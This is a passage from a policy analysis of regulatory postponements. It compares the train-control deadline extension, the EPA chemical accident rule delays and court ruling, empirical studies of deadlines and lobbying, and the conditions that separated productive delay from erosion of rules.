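- begun running trains under the system, on most of its required territory for Amtrak (the national passenger operator) and the largest freight railways, and on at least one section for others;
- adopted a schedule for finishing by the end of 2020 and certified in writing that it would comply.

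The U.S. Department of Transportation could accept a substitute for the third test from smaller railways. Otherwise it had little discretion because, as GAO notes, it had to grant the extension to any railway that qualified. The four tests in the 1970 car law required the head of the EPA to judge a company's good faith, but an inspector could check most of the railway tests by counting radios and locomotives.

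The tests seem to have hurried the slowest railways. In August 2018 nine had installed less than 90 per cent of their equipment and risked failing, according to Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018). By the following May the regulator reported that all 41 railways had complied, four by finishing and 37 by qualifying for more time, according to Informed Infrastructure's *GAO Report Finds Interoperability Issues Plague PTC Deployment*. Some of the 37 may have qualified only through the easier substitute test, so the result may overstate their progress.

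The table shows the regulator's figures as reported by PBS's *Railroads show little progress*, the Congressional Research Service, METRO Magazine's *FRA report finds industry on path to meeting PTC mandate* (2020) and the agency.

| Date | Required route miles with the system running |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9% of freight miles |
| June 2018 | 66% of freight miles |
| December 2019 | 96.3% of all miles |
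| September 2020 | 99.6% of all miles |
| 29 December 2020 | 100% (57,536 miles) |

The 2019 figure includes lines where railways were still testing the system on trains in normal service. Passenger railways were slower than the big freight companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that the system covered only 2 per cent of the passenger network in June 2018, but this is probably a misprint, since PBS reported 22 per cent of passenger train miles two years earlier.

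The mileage understates how hard the last stage was. At the end of 2019, only 7 of the 31 railways that had to make their systems work with other companies' trains had done so, according to GAO. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported that about 223 miles remained at the end of September 2020. In December the agency announced that the system was operating on all required miles and that it had certified every railway's equipment.

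### Deaths during the extension

Sumwalt (2018), in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, testifying as the NTSB's chairman, counted 22 accidents since the 2008 law that the system could have prevented. They killed 29 people. At least 17 of them died before the original deadline, including eight in an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015, so the extension cannot explain most of the toll. At least eight people died after it:

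- In June 2016 a freight train passed a stop signal near Panhandle, Texas, and hit another head-on, killing three crew members. GBH's *Positive Train Control Might Have Prevented Fatal Crash in June* (2016) reports that the track was due to have the system by the end of that year.
- In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph. Three passengers died. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) reports its finding that the system would have stopped the train before the curve.
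- In February 2018 an Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a parked freight train, killing two crew members. Sumwalt said a working system would have prevented the collision, according to the Press Herald.

A firm deadline might not have saved these eight people unless the government had been willing to halt trains, because most railways could not have finished installing train control by January 2016. Better protection in the meantime might have saved them. The DuPont train was making the first regular passenger trip on an upgraded line, and the line's owner had already identified that curve as needing train control. In December 2015 Congress had told passenger railways to plan safeguards wherever the speed limit dropped by more than 20 mph. That requirement could have served as an interim standard, but the regulator did not ask for plans covering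 new or upgraded lines, so nobody had submitted one for the DuPont curve.

At Cayce, workers had turned off the signals partly to prepare for the new system. The NTSB had already investigated a similar collision in Wyoming in 2016. After Cayce, it urged the regulator to require trains to approach such switches slowly, and the regulator responded by drafting voluntary advice.

By the definition used here, the delay was productive, because the requirement took effect in full and the railways had used the time. The rule had lost some of its reach for reasons other than the delay. In 2012 the regulator let railways avoid the requirement on about 10,000 of some 70,000 miles by rerouting toxic chemicals. By early 2018 it had also approved every request it had decided for exempting passenger terminals, according to Sumwalt's testimony to Congress, *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation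 in the United States* (2018). A commuter train that failed to stop at Hoboken terminal in New Jersey killed one person in 2016.

### Three postponements of the chemical accident rule

In April 2013 a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, exploded, killing 12 emergency workers and two members of the public. President Barack Obama ordered a review, and on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office, the EPA strengthened its accident-prevention rule, which could apply to about 12,500 plants. Plants would have until March 2018 to coordinate with local emergency services and until March 2021 to meet most of the other new requirements, such as outside audits, deeper investigations of accidents and studies of safer technology.

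The new administration postponed the rule three times. It first delayed the effective date by a week, along with those of 29 other EPA rules. Industry groups petitioned for reconsideration on 28 February, and in March the agency suspended the rule for 90 days. In June 2017 it delayed the rule another 20 months, to 19 February 2019, to decide whether to revise or cancel it. Community groups, a union of chemical workers and several states sued.

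### Why the court struck down the delay

In *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA lacked the power to order the delay and had not given adequate reasons for it.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for at most three months while reconsidering it. The agency had already used those months, so to delay the rule further it relied on its general power to set effective dates, which must ensure compliance "as expeditiously as practicable". The court held that an agency cannot use a general power to escape a specific limit. It also noted that the EPA had not found that plants needed 20 more months to comply. The agency wanted the time for its own deliberations, and the court described the delay as "calculated to enable non-compliance".

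Even if the EPA had had the power to delay the rule, its reasons would have been inadequate. The agency argued that it needed time to hear comments, but agencies regularly reconsider rules that are already in force. In January the EPA had explained its compliance dates in detail, including that it gave plants four years to start emergency exercises partly so that they could train staff. In June it set those dates aside without explaining what was wrong with them.

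The EPA also cited federal investigators' finding that the fire in West was arson. The judges answered that the agency had relied on many other accidents when it wrote the rule, and that the cause of the fire had no bearing on whether plants should coordinate with firefighters, some of whom had died there.

The EPA also claimed that the delay would save plants substantial costs with very little loss of safety. The court found these claims incompatible, because plants could save substantial compliance costs only by not doing the safety work. It held that a delay's effect must be measured against the rule as adopted, with companies preparing for its deadlines. An agency must therefore justify a postponement as a change in policy and cannot defend it as leaving things as they are.

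Earlier courts had reasoned similarly. In the 1982 case on toxic water pollutants, the judges called the reversal that comes with a postponement a "danger signal". In 1984 the D.C. Circuit rejected an agency's suspension of tyre-wear ratings, which the agency had defended by saying that a better policy might come later. In 2018 a New York appeals court held that the power to reconsider a rule does not include the power to delay it indefinitely.

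A US agency may also postpone a rule's effective date while a court reviews the rule. In 2017 a federal court in California ruled twice that an agency could not use this power after the effective date had passed, even if firms did not yet have to comply. The silica rule's effective date had passed when MSHA postponed it in 2026, but MSHA could cite a court order that had already halted the compliance dates.

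The duty to give reasons binds agencies but not Congress, so nobody could have challenged the 2015 railway extension on these grounds. Enforcing the duty in court is also slow, and the decision came 14 months into a 20-month delay. The judges called their holding "narrow" and confirmed that the EPA could still amend the rule, including its dates, if it justified the changes.

### What happened to the rule

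In December 2019, the EPA rescinded or weakened much of its 2017 chemical plant safety rule. The duty to coordinate with emergency services had taken effect after the court's decision, but most of the other deadlines were still more than a year away. The EPA acknowledges in its history of the rule that most of the 2017 provisions never took effect.

In 2024 the agency restored many of them, with compliance dates in May 2027 and May 2028, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering these too, and in February 2026 EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* proposed cutting them back. Existing plants would no longer have to study safer technology, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane expected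 a final rule by the end of the year, according to its *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). On 24 September Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the changes as a proposal.

The delay counts as erosion, and the long original schedule made it easier. The EPA set most deadlines four years after it adopted the rule, a full presidential term, and required little of plants before then. Companies had not yet had to spend much, so the next administration could withdraw the requirements before they became binding. The 2024 rule has the same weakness. If the EPA finishes its changes before May 2027, it will again have removed requirements before any plant had to meet them.

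The harm from delay is harder to measure at chemical plants than on the railways, where the NTSB investigated each accident and judged whether train control could have prevented it. Earthjustice's *Community Groups Force EPA to End Delay of Chemical Disaster Rule* counted more than 58 major chemical incidents during the delay, but the count doesn't show how many the rule would have prevented. Earthjustice also represented groups that had sued. Most of the requirements would not have applied until 2021 even without the delay, and the EPA had been unable to estimate how many accidents they would prevent.

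The evidence of capture is stronger for the chemical plant rule than for the railways, but it is incomplete. Industry groups asked the EPA to reconsider the rule, and it agreed. They then defended the delay in court alongside the agency. They had argued that the rule would increase security risks, but the EPA listed their objections without endorsing them and conceded that it had not reached that conclusion. The administration had also frozen dozens of unrelated rules before the groups petitioned, so it might have postponed this one even without their petitions.

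## Statistical evidence on deadlines, patents and lobbying

The railways finished installing train control, but most of the 2017 chemical accident rule never took effect. Case histories like these can explain how one postponement led to its result, but they can't show what postponements usually do, partly because people tend to write about unusual rules. Other researchers have counted patents, drug approvals, finished rules and lobbying requests across many companies or decisions. One odd case matters less in such data, but the counts are often a poor measure of what a rule achieved, and very few measure a postponement directly.

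### Patents under the American exhaust limits

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tested whether the exhaust limits made companies invent. They searched the US patent database by keyword and patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and were left with 2,098 patents on car emission control that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998.

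Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, just after Congress had ordered the 90 per cent cuts, and began to fall in the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, while Congress and the EPA were adding no new limits, and then rose again. To test the link between strictness and patents, Lee and colleagues measured strictness by the cost of the control equipment on each car. They divided the years into seven periods and estimated the relation between cost and patents in each, allowing for the total number of car patents. For both carmakers and their suppliers, higher costs went with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two strictest laws.

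For 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the limits again, the relation was negative, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect the delay. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how a postponement affected innovation, but the result is fragile. Pooling all the companies gave an estimate of −0.009 (standard error 0.004). Comparing each of the 15 most active companies with its own record gave −0.005 (standard error 0.006), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

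They also offer a rival explanation, that the industry had already invented the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and only had to perfect it. Patenting began to fall after the first postponements but before the 1977 law, so the timing doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The measure of strictness is also a problem because it records the cost of equipment already on cars, whereas companies invent for limits they expect to face. Costs jumped in 1975 with the first catalysts and again in 1981 with three-way catalysts, years after much of the inventing. Patents would therefore fall while costs rose even without any delay. Each period also covers only four or five years.

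Two later articles from the same project bear on who benefits from a strict deadline. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, found that the limits made American companies more inventive than their foreign rivals, but only in the early years. Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010), in *Forcing technological change*, reported that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took the lead. That supports Ruckelshaus's decision in 1973 to give weight to the catalyst suppliers' evidence, since they knew the technology at least as well as the carmakers did.

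The same carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at the same time. In 1970 the federal road safety agency required automatic protection for people in the front seats, which in practice meant airbags, by July 1973. The industry fought both rules, but the exhaust limits mostly took effect, while the airbag rule changed repeatedly and missed its goals. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the pair of rules close to an ideal natural experiment.

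One explanation, from the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, is that the safety agency could postpone its own rule while the EPA needed an act of Congress. This fits Kleit's model but overstates the contrast, because the EPA itself granted delays in 1973 and 1975, within limits Congress had set. Lee and colleagues also object that the explanation ignores the technology, which carmakers and suppliers had to develop together in both cases. The two rules differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered.

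### Electric cars and European suppliers

Patents are most useful to a regulator if they reveal progress before any product reaches the market. *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies* (Sierzchula and Nemet, 2015) examined this for California's electric car quotas, using the 21 largest carmakers from 1991 to 2013. It concluded that patents can serve as an early indicator, as long as the analyst looks at the global industry and not only at California.

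That condition makes it harder to credit the mandate. Carmakers also had reasons outside California to work on batteries and motors, such as Toyota's hybrid for the Japanese market, so a rise in patents may have had little to do with the quotas. Nor does a patent commit a company to production, and carmakers had stopped producing battery electric cars by 2003. At the Board's reviews, a patent count would have been better evidence than the companies' own statements, but a company could have raised its count without preparing to sell any electric cars.

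*Shifting Gears* (Gessner, 2025) gives more convincing evidence about cause and effect. The EU required carmakers to cut the average emissions of their new cars from 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2015 to 95 in 2020, and Gessner asked whether this pressure made their suppliers invent. A simple comparison would mislead because a carmaker that launches an electric car lowers its emissions and takes on suppliers of electric parts at the same time.

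Gessner therefore looked for outside pressure. Diesel cars emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol cars, and many carmakers relied on them to meet the limits. In September 2015 the American authorities accused Volkswagen of cheating in diesel emission tests. Diesel's share of European sales then fell from more than half in 2014 to 34 per cent in 2019. Carmakers that had relied on diesel were suddenly further from meeting the limits, so their existing suppliers faced more demand for cleaner technology than other suppliers did.

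Gessner measured strictness by how far a carmaker's average emissions stood above its 2020 target. For each extra percentage point, a supplier's applications for patents on electric and other low-emission technology rose by 11.2 per cent in the following year, or 1.34 patents for the average supplier. Patents on combustion engines did not change detectably. The gain came from suppliers that already had expertise in clean technology, so the rule seems to have sped up existing research more than it led other suppliers to start.

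The method is valid only if suppliers of diesel-dependent carmakers did not otherwise differ from other suppliers in ways that affected their research. Gessner rules out an effect through the suppliers' finances. But a company that made diesel parts might have turned to electric ones because it expected diesel to disappear. In a comparison of two five-year periods, when Gessner controlled for how far each supplier had already specialised in clean technology, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

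The 2020 target also stayed the same throughout, so Gessner's figures measure the effect of more pressure under a fixed deadline. They suggest that the EU's averaging of the 2025 limit could reduce supplier innovation somewhat, but only if relief discourages invention about as much as pressure encourages it, which Gessner did not test.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Regulators have deadlines too, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has unusually clear ones. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees, and in return it has agreed to decide on most applications within a set time. By 2008 its target was to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months.

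In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later defined capture with Moss, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American drug label.

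The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, a senior FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That seems hard to reconcile with the study, in which fewer than a third of the drugs counted as near-deadline approvals.

Carpenter published corrected figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original study had missed four or five black box warnings, and Carpenter said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. The new rates were 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). With numbers this small, adding the few missed warnings was enough to cut the ratio from nearly five to one to three to one.

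The finding still held after the correction, but the explanation for it did not. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often, and the drugs may also turn out worse. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA had approved after the deadline, which should have been the most difficult, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the finding.

A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), found that approvals pile up before deadlines and again linked those approvals to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out other causes and contained data errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the first study, and the agency and its critics never agreed on a figure.

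If Carpenter's finding is right, it supports some delays, because a regulator that has to test laboratories or approve equipment by a fixed date may do the work badly. A short extension could then do more good than harm. The finding provides little evidence about extensions for companies, since the FDA's deadlines did not cover their work.

### Whether deadlines speed up rule-writing

When Congress tells an agency to write a rule, it sometimes sets a deadline. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that about 8 per cent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline and that deadlines made agencies only modestly faster. Agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for the more important rules, according to figures quoted by Wu (2025) in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*.

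The averages below come from the Unified Agenda, the government's register of planned and current rules. They measure the days from a rule's proposal to its completion and include only completed rules.

| Rules, by year of proposal | With a deadline | Without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, 1983–2008 | 437 | 455 |
| Significant rules, 1995–2008 | 487 | 508 |
| Routine rules, 1995–2008 | 311 | 395 |

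Deadlines were therefore associated with about a fifth less time for routine rules but only 4 per cent less for significant ones, which companies have most reason to fight. These figures measure time from the proposal, so they leave out the years an agency may spend before proposing a rule.

Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied federal rules proposed over ten years and measured lateness against the agencies' own published target dates. Agencies were more likely to finish rules with statutory deadlines, apparently because the deadlines led them to announce targets. But they also missed their targets by more on these rules than on rules without statutory deadlines.

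Agencies often miss statutory deadlines. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, studied rules with statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2012 and note that agencies sometimes never issue the rule. Wu cites an audit in which the EPA had missed 256 of its 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act, or 76 per cent. The R Street Institute (2018), which counted more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines, found that agencies met nearly 80 per cent of the deadlines that courts set. Agencies may meet court deadlines more often because judges can punish them for disobeying. But courts also set easier deadlines than Congress does, because they often fix a date after hearing how long the agency needs. Congress, for example, asked financial regulators in 2010 for more than 400 rules within a year of its post-crisis banking law.

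*A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws from 1995 to 2014 and rules from 1997 to 2014, reports that Congress sets more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finish rules faster in those years, and faster still if the rules have deadlines. Some of the apparent effect of deadlines may therefore come from having a Congress and a president who both want the rule.

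Carrigan and Mills (2019) found in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* that courts appear more likely to overturn rules that agencies finished quickly. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under a deadline more often issue a binding rule first and invite comments later. Wu proposes rewarding agencies that finish rules on time by relaxing judicial review of those rules, but concedes that the agencies might then make worse choices. If Carrigan and Mills are right, the reward would protect the rules most likely to contain mistakes.

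### Measuring influence over the Basel rules

Two articles in a 2012 issue of the *Review of International Political Economy* disagreed about whether banks had captured the Basel Committee. In *From Failure to Failure*, Ranjit Lall compared the Committee's stated aims with the rules it produced in Basel II, the 2004 agreement that let large banks use their own risk models, and in the 2010 package. Lall concluded that the largest international banks had bent the rules in their favour, mainly because they reached the regulators before smaller banks and other groups knew what was under discussion.

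Kevin Young examined lobbying over Basel II in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* and agreed that the banks had extensive access. But he found that their success was uneven and that the Basel Committee resisted many of their requests.

The two can both be partly right, because access, lobbying and outcome are different things. Access is who meets the regulators and when, lobbying is what those people ask for, and the outcome is how far the final rule differs from the one the regulators would otherwise have written. A bank with excellent access may fail to get what it wants, and an industry that already agrees with its regulators may not need to lobby. Counting meetings would overstate influence in the first case and miss it in the second.

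Even a direct comparison of requests with results can mislead. Suppose regulators intend to require a capital ratio of 8 per cent. Banks could live with 7, ask for 4, and get 7. They seem to have done badly, because they won only one point of the four-point cut they requested, yet they got everything they wanted. If the banks had talked the regulators down to 7 before the first draft, the draft and the final rule would be identical, and comparing them would reveal no influence. Lall's argument about early access concerns this kind of influence, which leaves the fewest documents.

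Counting successful requests also treats them as equal, although one change to a risk weight may matter more than 20 changes of wording. Even a large change in the banks' favour is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test if the banks were right, as they partly were about the double counting of risks in the 2023 American proposal. Neither article covers the later retreats from the 2017 package, when banks sought postponement as well as softer rules.

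### The diesel cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had illegally agreed to limit the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The cleaning technology injects a fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, and the tank for the fluid takes up boot space. The companies agreed through meetings and emails to keep their tanks small. In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimated the companies' gains from the agreement and the harm to everyone else.

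In data on European car sales, tank sizes and road tests from 2007 to 2018, the average tank held 16 litres, about 13 litres less than a car needed to meet the limit. More than 70 per cent of diesel cars broke the limit on the road, and diesels emitted three times the limit on average.

In their model, a company with a small tank gains customers from rivals with large ones, so each company would like the others to comply. Cheating together makes sense only if it lowers the expected punishment. It may do so because a regulator hesitates to punish a whole industry or because buyers blame each company less. Cheating together also makes detection less likely, since a rival that is also cheating has no reason to report anyone and a small tank looks normal if every car has one.

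Alé-Chilet and colleagues calculated that the agreement cut the three companies' expected penalties by at least €150 million to €571 million. Buyers gained from larger boots and cheaper cars, but the extra pollution left society with a net loss of between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion. The ranges are wide because nobody knows what tanks the companies would have chosen without the agreement. One assumption is that the whole industry would have obeyed the limit, and another is that it would have violated the limit less than it did.

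The companies were secretly breaking a rule already in force, so the study does not show that industries agree to miss future deadlines. But missed deadlines raise the same punishment problem, because an industry that is late together is even harder to punish than Chrysler was alone in 1973. The study also supports the reasoning behind the 1969 settlement, which used competition law to stop carmakers from jointly delaying controls.

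### Why delayed rules look worse than they are

Regulators are most likely to postpone rules that are already in trouble. A comparison of hundreds of rules would therefore probably show that the postponed ones ended up weaker, but this would prove very little about the effect of delay.

Suppose 50 of 100 rules are hard to comply with, and 60 per cent of those fail whether or not regulators delay them. The other 50 are easy, and 10 per cent of those fail. Regulators delay 40 of the hard rules and 10 of the easy ones.

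| | Delayed rules | Rules kept on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 40, of which 24 fail | 10, of which 6 fail |
| Easy rules | 10, of which 1 fails | 40, of which 4 fail |
| Share that fail | 50% | 20% |

In this example delay does no harm, yet delayed rules fail two and a half times as often. The bias can also favor delay. Congress gave railways the final two years of their extension only if they had installed the equipment, so a study of such extensions would make delay look better than it is.

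Adjusting for difficulty would help, but researchers would have to measure it largely from companies' own estimates of cost and feasibility, which companies have the most reason to distort. Political opposition is just as hard to measure, and it can cause both the delay and the later weakening.

Gessner avoided a similar problem by using a shock that hit some companies harder than others for reasons unrelated to their research. A study of postponements would need a similar shock. The Basel Committee's pandemic delay would not work because it applied to every member, leaving no comparison group. The freeze that new American presidents impose is more promising because it applies to rules based on their dates. Researchers could compare rules that took effect just before an inauguration with rules due just after it. The comparison could still be biased, because departing administrations rush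 out some of their most disputed rules in their last weeks, and the officials who impose the freeze are often the ones who want to weaken those rules.

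## Which conditions separated productive delay from erosion

Until somebody runs such a study, the best way to judge postponements is to compare the cases directly, as the table does for 15 delays. "A firm ready" shows whether at least one company, bank or grower could comply, or nearly could, when the government granted the extra time. "Old rule" means only the earlier, weaker requirement applied in the meantime. The 2010 bank ratios were phased in rather than postponed, but they raise the same question of how firms use added time.

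| Delay | Final requirement fixed in law | Interim standard | Milestones | Conditions on extra time | Independent technical judge | Relief ends by itself | A firm ready | Content reopened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust: hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, 1973 | Statute | Yes | One, in 1980 | In 1973 only | Yes | Yes | Nearly | No | Productive |
| Car exhaust: nitrogen oxides, 1974 | Statute | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Erosion |
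| California electric car quotas, 1996 | Agency rule | Weak | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | No | From 1998 | Erosion |
| EU car limit for 2025 | EU law | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Bank capital ratios, 2010 | National law | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Productive |
| Bank liquidity ratio, 2013 | National law | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mild erosion |
| 2017 bank rules, UK | Agency rule | Old rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | Abroad | Slightly | Open |
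| 2017 bank rules, EU trading book | EU law with a relief clause | Reporting only | No | No | No | Yes | Abroad | From 2026 | Erosion |
| 2017 bank rules, US | Never adopted | Old rule | No | No | No | No | Abroad | Yes | Erosion |
| CFCs in developing countries | Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Productive |
| Methyl bromide for critical uses, 2005 | Treaty | Yearly caps | No | Yes | Yes | Yearly | Yes | No | Full strength, 11 years late |
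| HFC limits for supermarkets, 2026 | Agency rule | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Train control, 2015 | Statute | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A few | No | Productive |
| Chemical accident rule, 2017 | Agency rule | Old rule | No | No | No | Yes | Not known | Yes | Erosion |
| Silica limit in mines, 2025 | Agency rule | Old rule | No | No | No | No | Not known | From 2026 | Erosion so far |

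### An end date, and who can move it

All four productive delays had an end date that would take effect unless somebody changed it. So did five of the seven that eroded, so an end date alone does little to distinguish the two groups. Who can change the date matters more. The railways needed an act of Congress to get more time, whereas the EPA could postpone its chemical accident rule by publishing a notice. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) draws 12 conditions from the research on environmental rules. One is that firms are more likely to innovate when they do not expect a higher authority to overrule the regulator. Hart adds that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees innovation.

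A deadline in a statute also gives outsiders something to enforce. Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, recommend giving agencies wide discretion but constraining it with deadlines, citizen lawsuits and a role for state governments, because agencies with unlimited discretion may do nothing.

American water pollution law is the main evidence against relying on statutes. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) reports that nearly 15 per cent of industrial dischargers, including 46 per cent of iron and steel plants, missed the law's first deadline in July 1977. Companies argued that the EPA had issued its guidelines too late, and Congress extended the deadlines. Congress also rewrote the nitrogen oxides limit that it had set itself. Legal Planet warns that unworkable dates can lead companies, and eventually courts, to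 treat legal requirements as aspirations. The British bank rules may show the opposite, that a deadline can hold even when the regulator is free to rewrite the rules at any time. The regulator moved the start date three times but kept 2030 as the year of full effect.

### What binds firms while they wait

An interim standard reduces harm during a delay and can get firms to begin investing. The 1973 exhaust limits did both. The old silica limit protects miners to some extent but gives mine owners no reason to install anything new.

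An interim standard can also lead firms to install the wrong equipment. In 1977 California's limits were stricter than the national ones but weaker than the final limits. Carmakers met California's limits by adding devices to existing engines, and Muskie reported that the cars used 11 per cent more fuel than those sold elsewhere. Ashford and colleagues describe a similar problem with the first American limit on asbestos in workplaces. Factories could meet it with hoods and vacuum systems, so they had little reason to develop substitutes for asbestos.

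The lead rule of 1978 avoided this problem. It limited lead in workplace air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, but gave battery makers and lead recyclers five years to install the necessary equipment and primary smelters ten years. Workers could wear respirators in the meantime, which protected them without committing companies to a temporary technology. Ashford and colleagues found that primary smelters developed a one-step process that exposed workers to much less lead, and that battery makers found a less dusty way to form the metal grids in batteries. But one of the new recycling processes could not meet the limit through equipment alone.

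All four productive cases had milestones, though the car law had only one. The 1977 compromise set carbon monoxide at 7.0 grams per mile for 1980 and 3.4 for 1981, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977). The law also let the EPA waive the 1981 figure. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers, dates the full limit to 1983, so some cars probably got two more years. The liquidity ratio is evidence against milestones as a safeguard, because regulators loosened its content even though it had a step every year.

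### Making firms earn the time

None of the seven delays that ended in erosion required firms to pass a test to get more time. Three of the four productive delays did, as did the methyl bromide exemptions. A test rewards firms that have prepared and exposes those that haven't. The bank capital ratios worked without one, probably because investors were already distinguishing strong banks from weak ones.

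A test can also be so awkward that hardly anyone uses it. In 1977 Congress created "innovation waivers", which gave a plant extra time under the Clean Air Act if it tried a new way of controlling pollution. By January 1980 the EPA had received about 23 applications and approved one. An applicant with a new plant had to show both that its technology was not yet adequately demonstrated and that it would work. The EPA gave the programme to its enforcement staff, who read the provisions narrowly because they feared that many companies would apply just to delay compliance. The law also offered delays that required no innovation, which made the waivers less attractive. The railways' tests were easier to apply, and a railway that failed them had no easier way to get more time.

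Tests also need a penalty that a regulator is willing to impose. A Pennsylvania power station with an innovation waiver cut its sulphur dioxide emissions from more than 3.0 pounds per unit of heat to 1.4, slightly above the 1.2 limit, and the EPA chose not to fine it. That was sensible for a company that had nearly succeeded, but Chrysler got relief in 1973 after trying much less. The 1977 amendments introduced a penalty based on the cost of compliance, so that companies would not profit from delay, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*. The charge grows with the money a company has saved, so a regulator can impose it without closing a factory.

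### Outside judges and prepared firms

Outside experts helped tighten the ozone treaty and gave the EPA a check on carmakers in 1973, but they were less effective elsewhere. The White House overrode the National Academy of Sciences in 1975, and California's battery specialists did not study the market. The methyl bromide committee mostly approved what the United States asked for, although the critical uses it reviewed fell while the unreviewed quarantine uses did not. Train control succeeded without outside review because its tests were easy to check.

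In all four productive cases, at least one firm was close to compliance when the delay began. Such a firm shows that the requirement is achievable and has a commercial reason to defend the rule. No firm was close to the original nitrogen oxides limit or to California's 10 per cent quota. Wallace, in *Driving Technology*, argues that relations between California's regulators and the industry were so poor that the regulators could not tell forcing a technology from forcing its commercialisation. Carmakers could build electric cars, but not ones that enough people would buy at a price that covered the cost.

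A rule may not survive even when firms have prepared for it. Refrigeration manufacturers had invested based on the original HFC dates and still lost. Firms also prepare partly because deadlines are credible. According to Hudson's *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave suggested that Chrysler may have spent so much less than General Motors and Ford on emission control because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law.

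### Reopening the content

Every delay that ended in erosion involved a change in the rule's content, but this is partly true by definition, because erosion means a weaker rule. It is more useful to ask whether the change could have been predicted. In four cases, regulators or legislators reopened the content along with the date. In the other three they did so later: about 19 months after the first delay for silica, two years after for California's quotas, and after two postponements for the EU's trading-book rules. A delay that changes only the date is therefore only weak evidence that the rule will keep its strength.

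Reopening a rule can also improve it, as it did with the trading-book rules, which were corrected in 2019. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives to revisit existing rules. Only five both gathered new evidence and changed rules in response, including the reviews of air quality standards, which the law requires every five years, and the investigation of air accidents. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided what to do about it. The study also found that Congress or another outside body, not the agencies themselves, had imposed this separation.

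The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) reports that agencies review rules more reliably when a statute requires review "every five years" than when it requires review "periodically". Carlson and Burtraw argue that such reviews make rules last longer, because companies can plan for changes and a new government cannot easily discard the accumulated evidence. However, frequent review can be as unsettling as none. For example, the yearly decisions on how much biofuel American petrol must contain have sometimes come after the year had ended.

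The air quality standards stay in force while scientists review them, whereas the EPA suspended the chemical accident rule and reviewed it itself. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Wiener and Bennear (2019) conclude that the usual review, in which an agency re-examines one of its own rules, is mainly suited to reducing that rule's cost. When an agency delays a rule to reconsider it, the agency is therefore more likely to loosen the rule than to tighten it.

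### Questions to ask about a new delay

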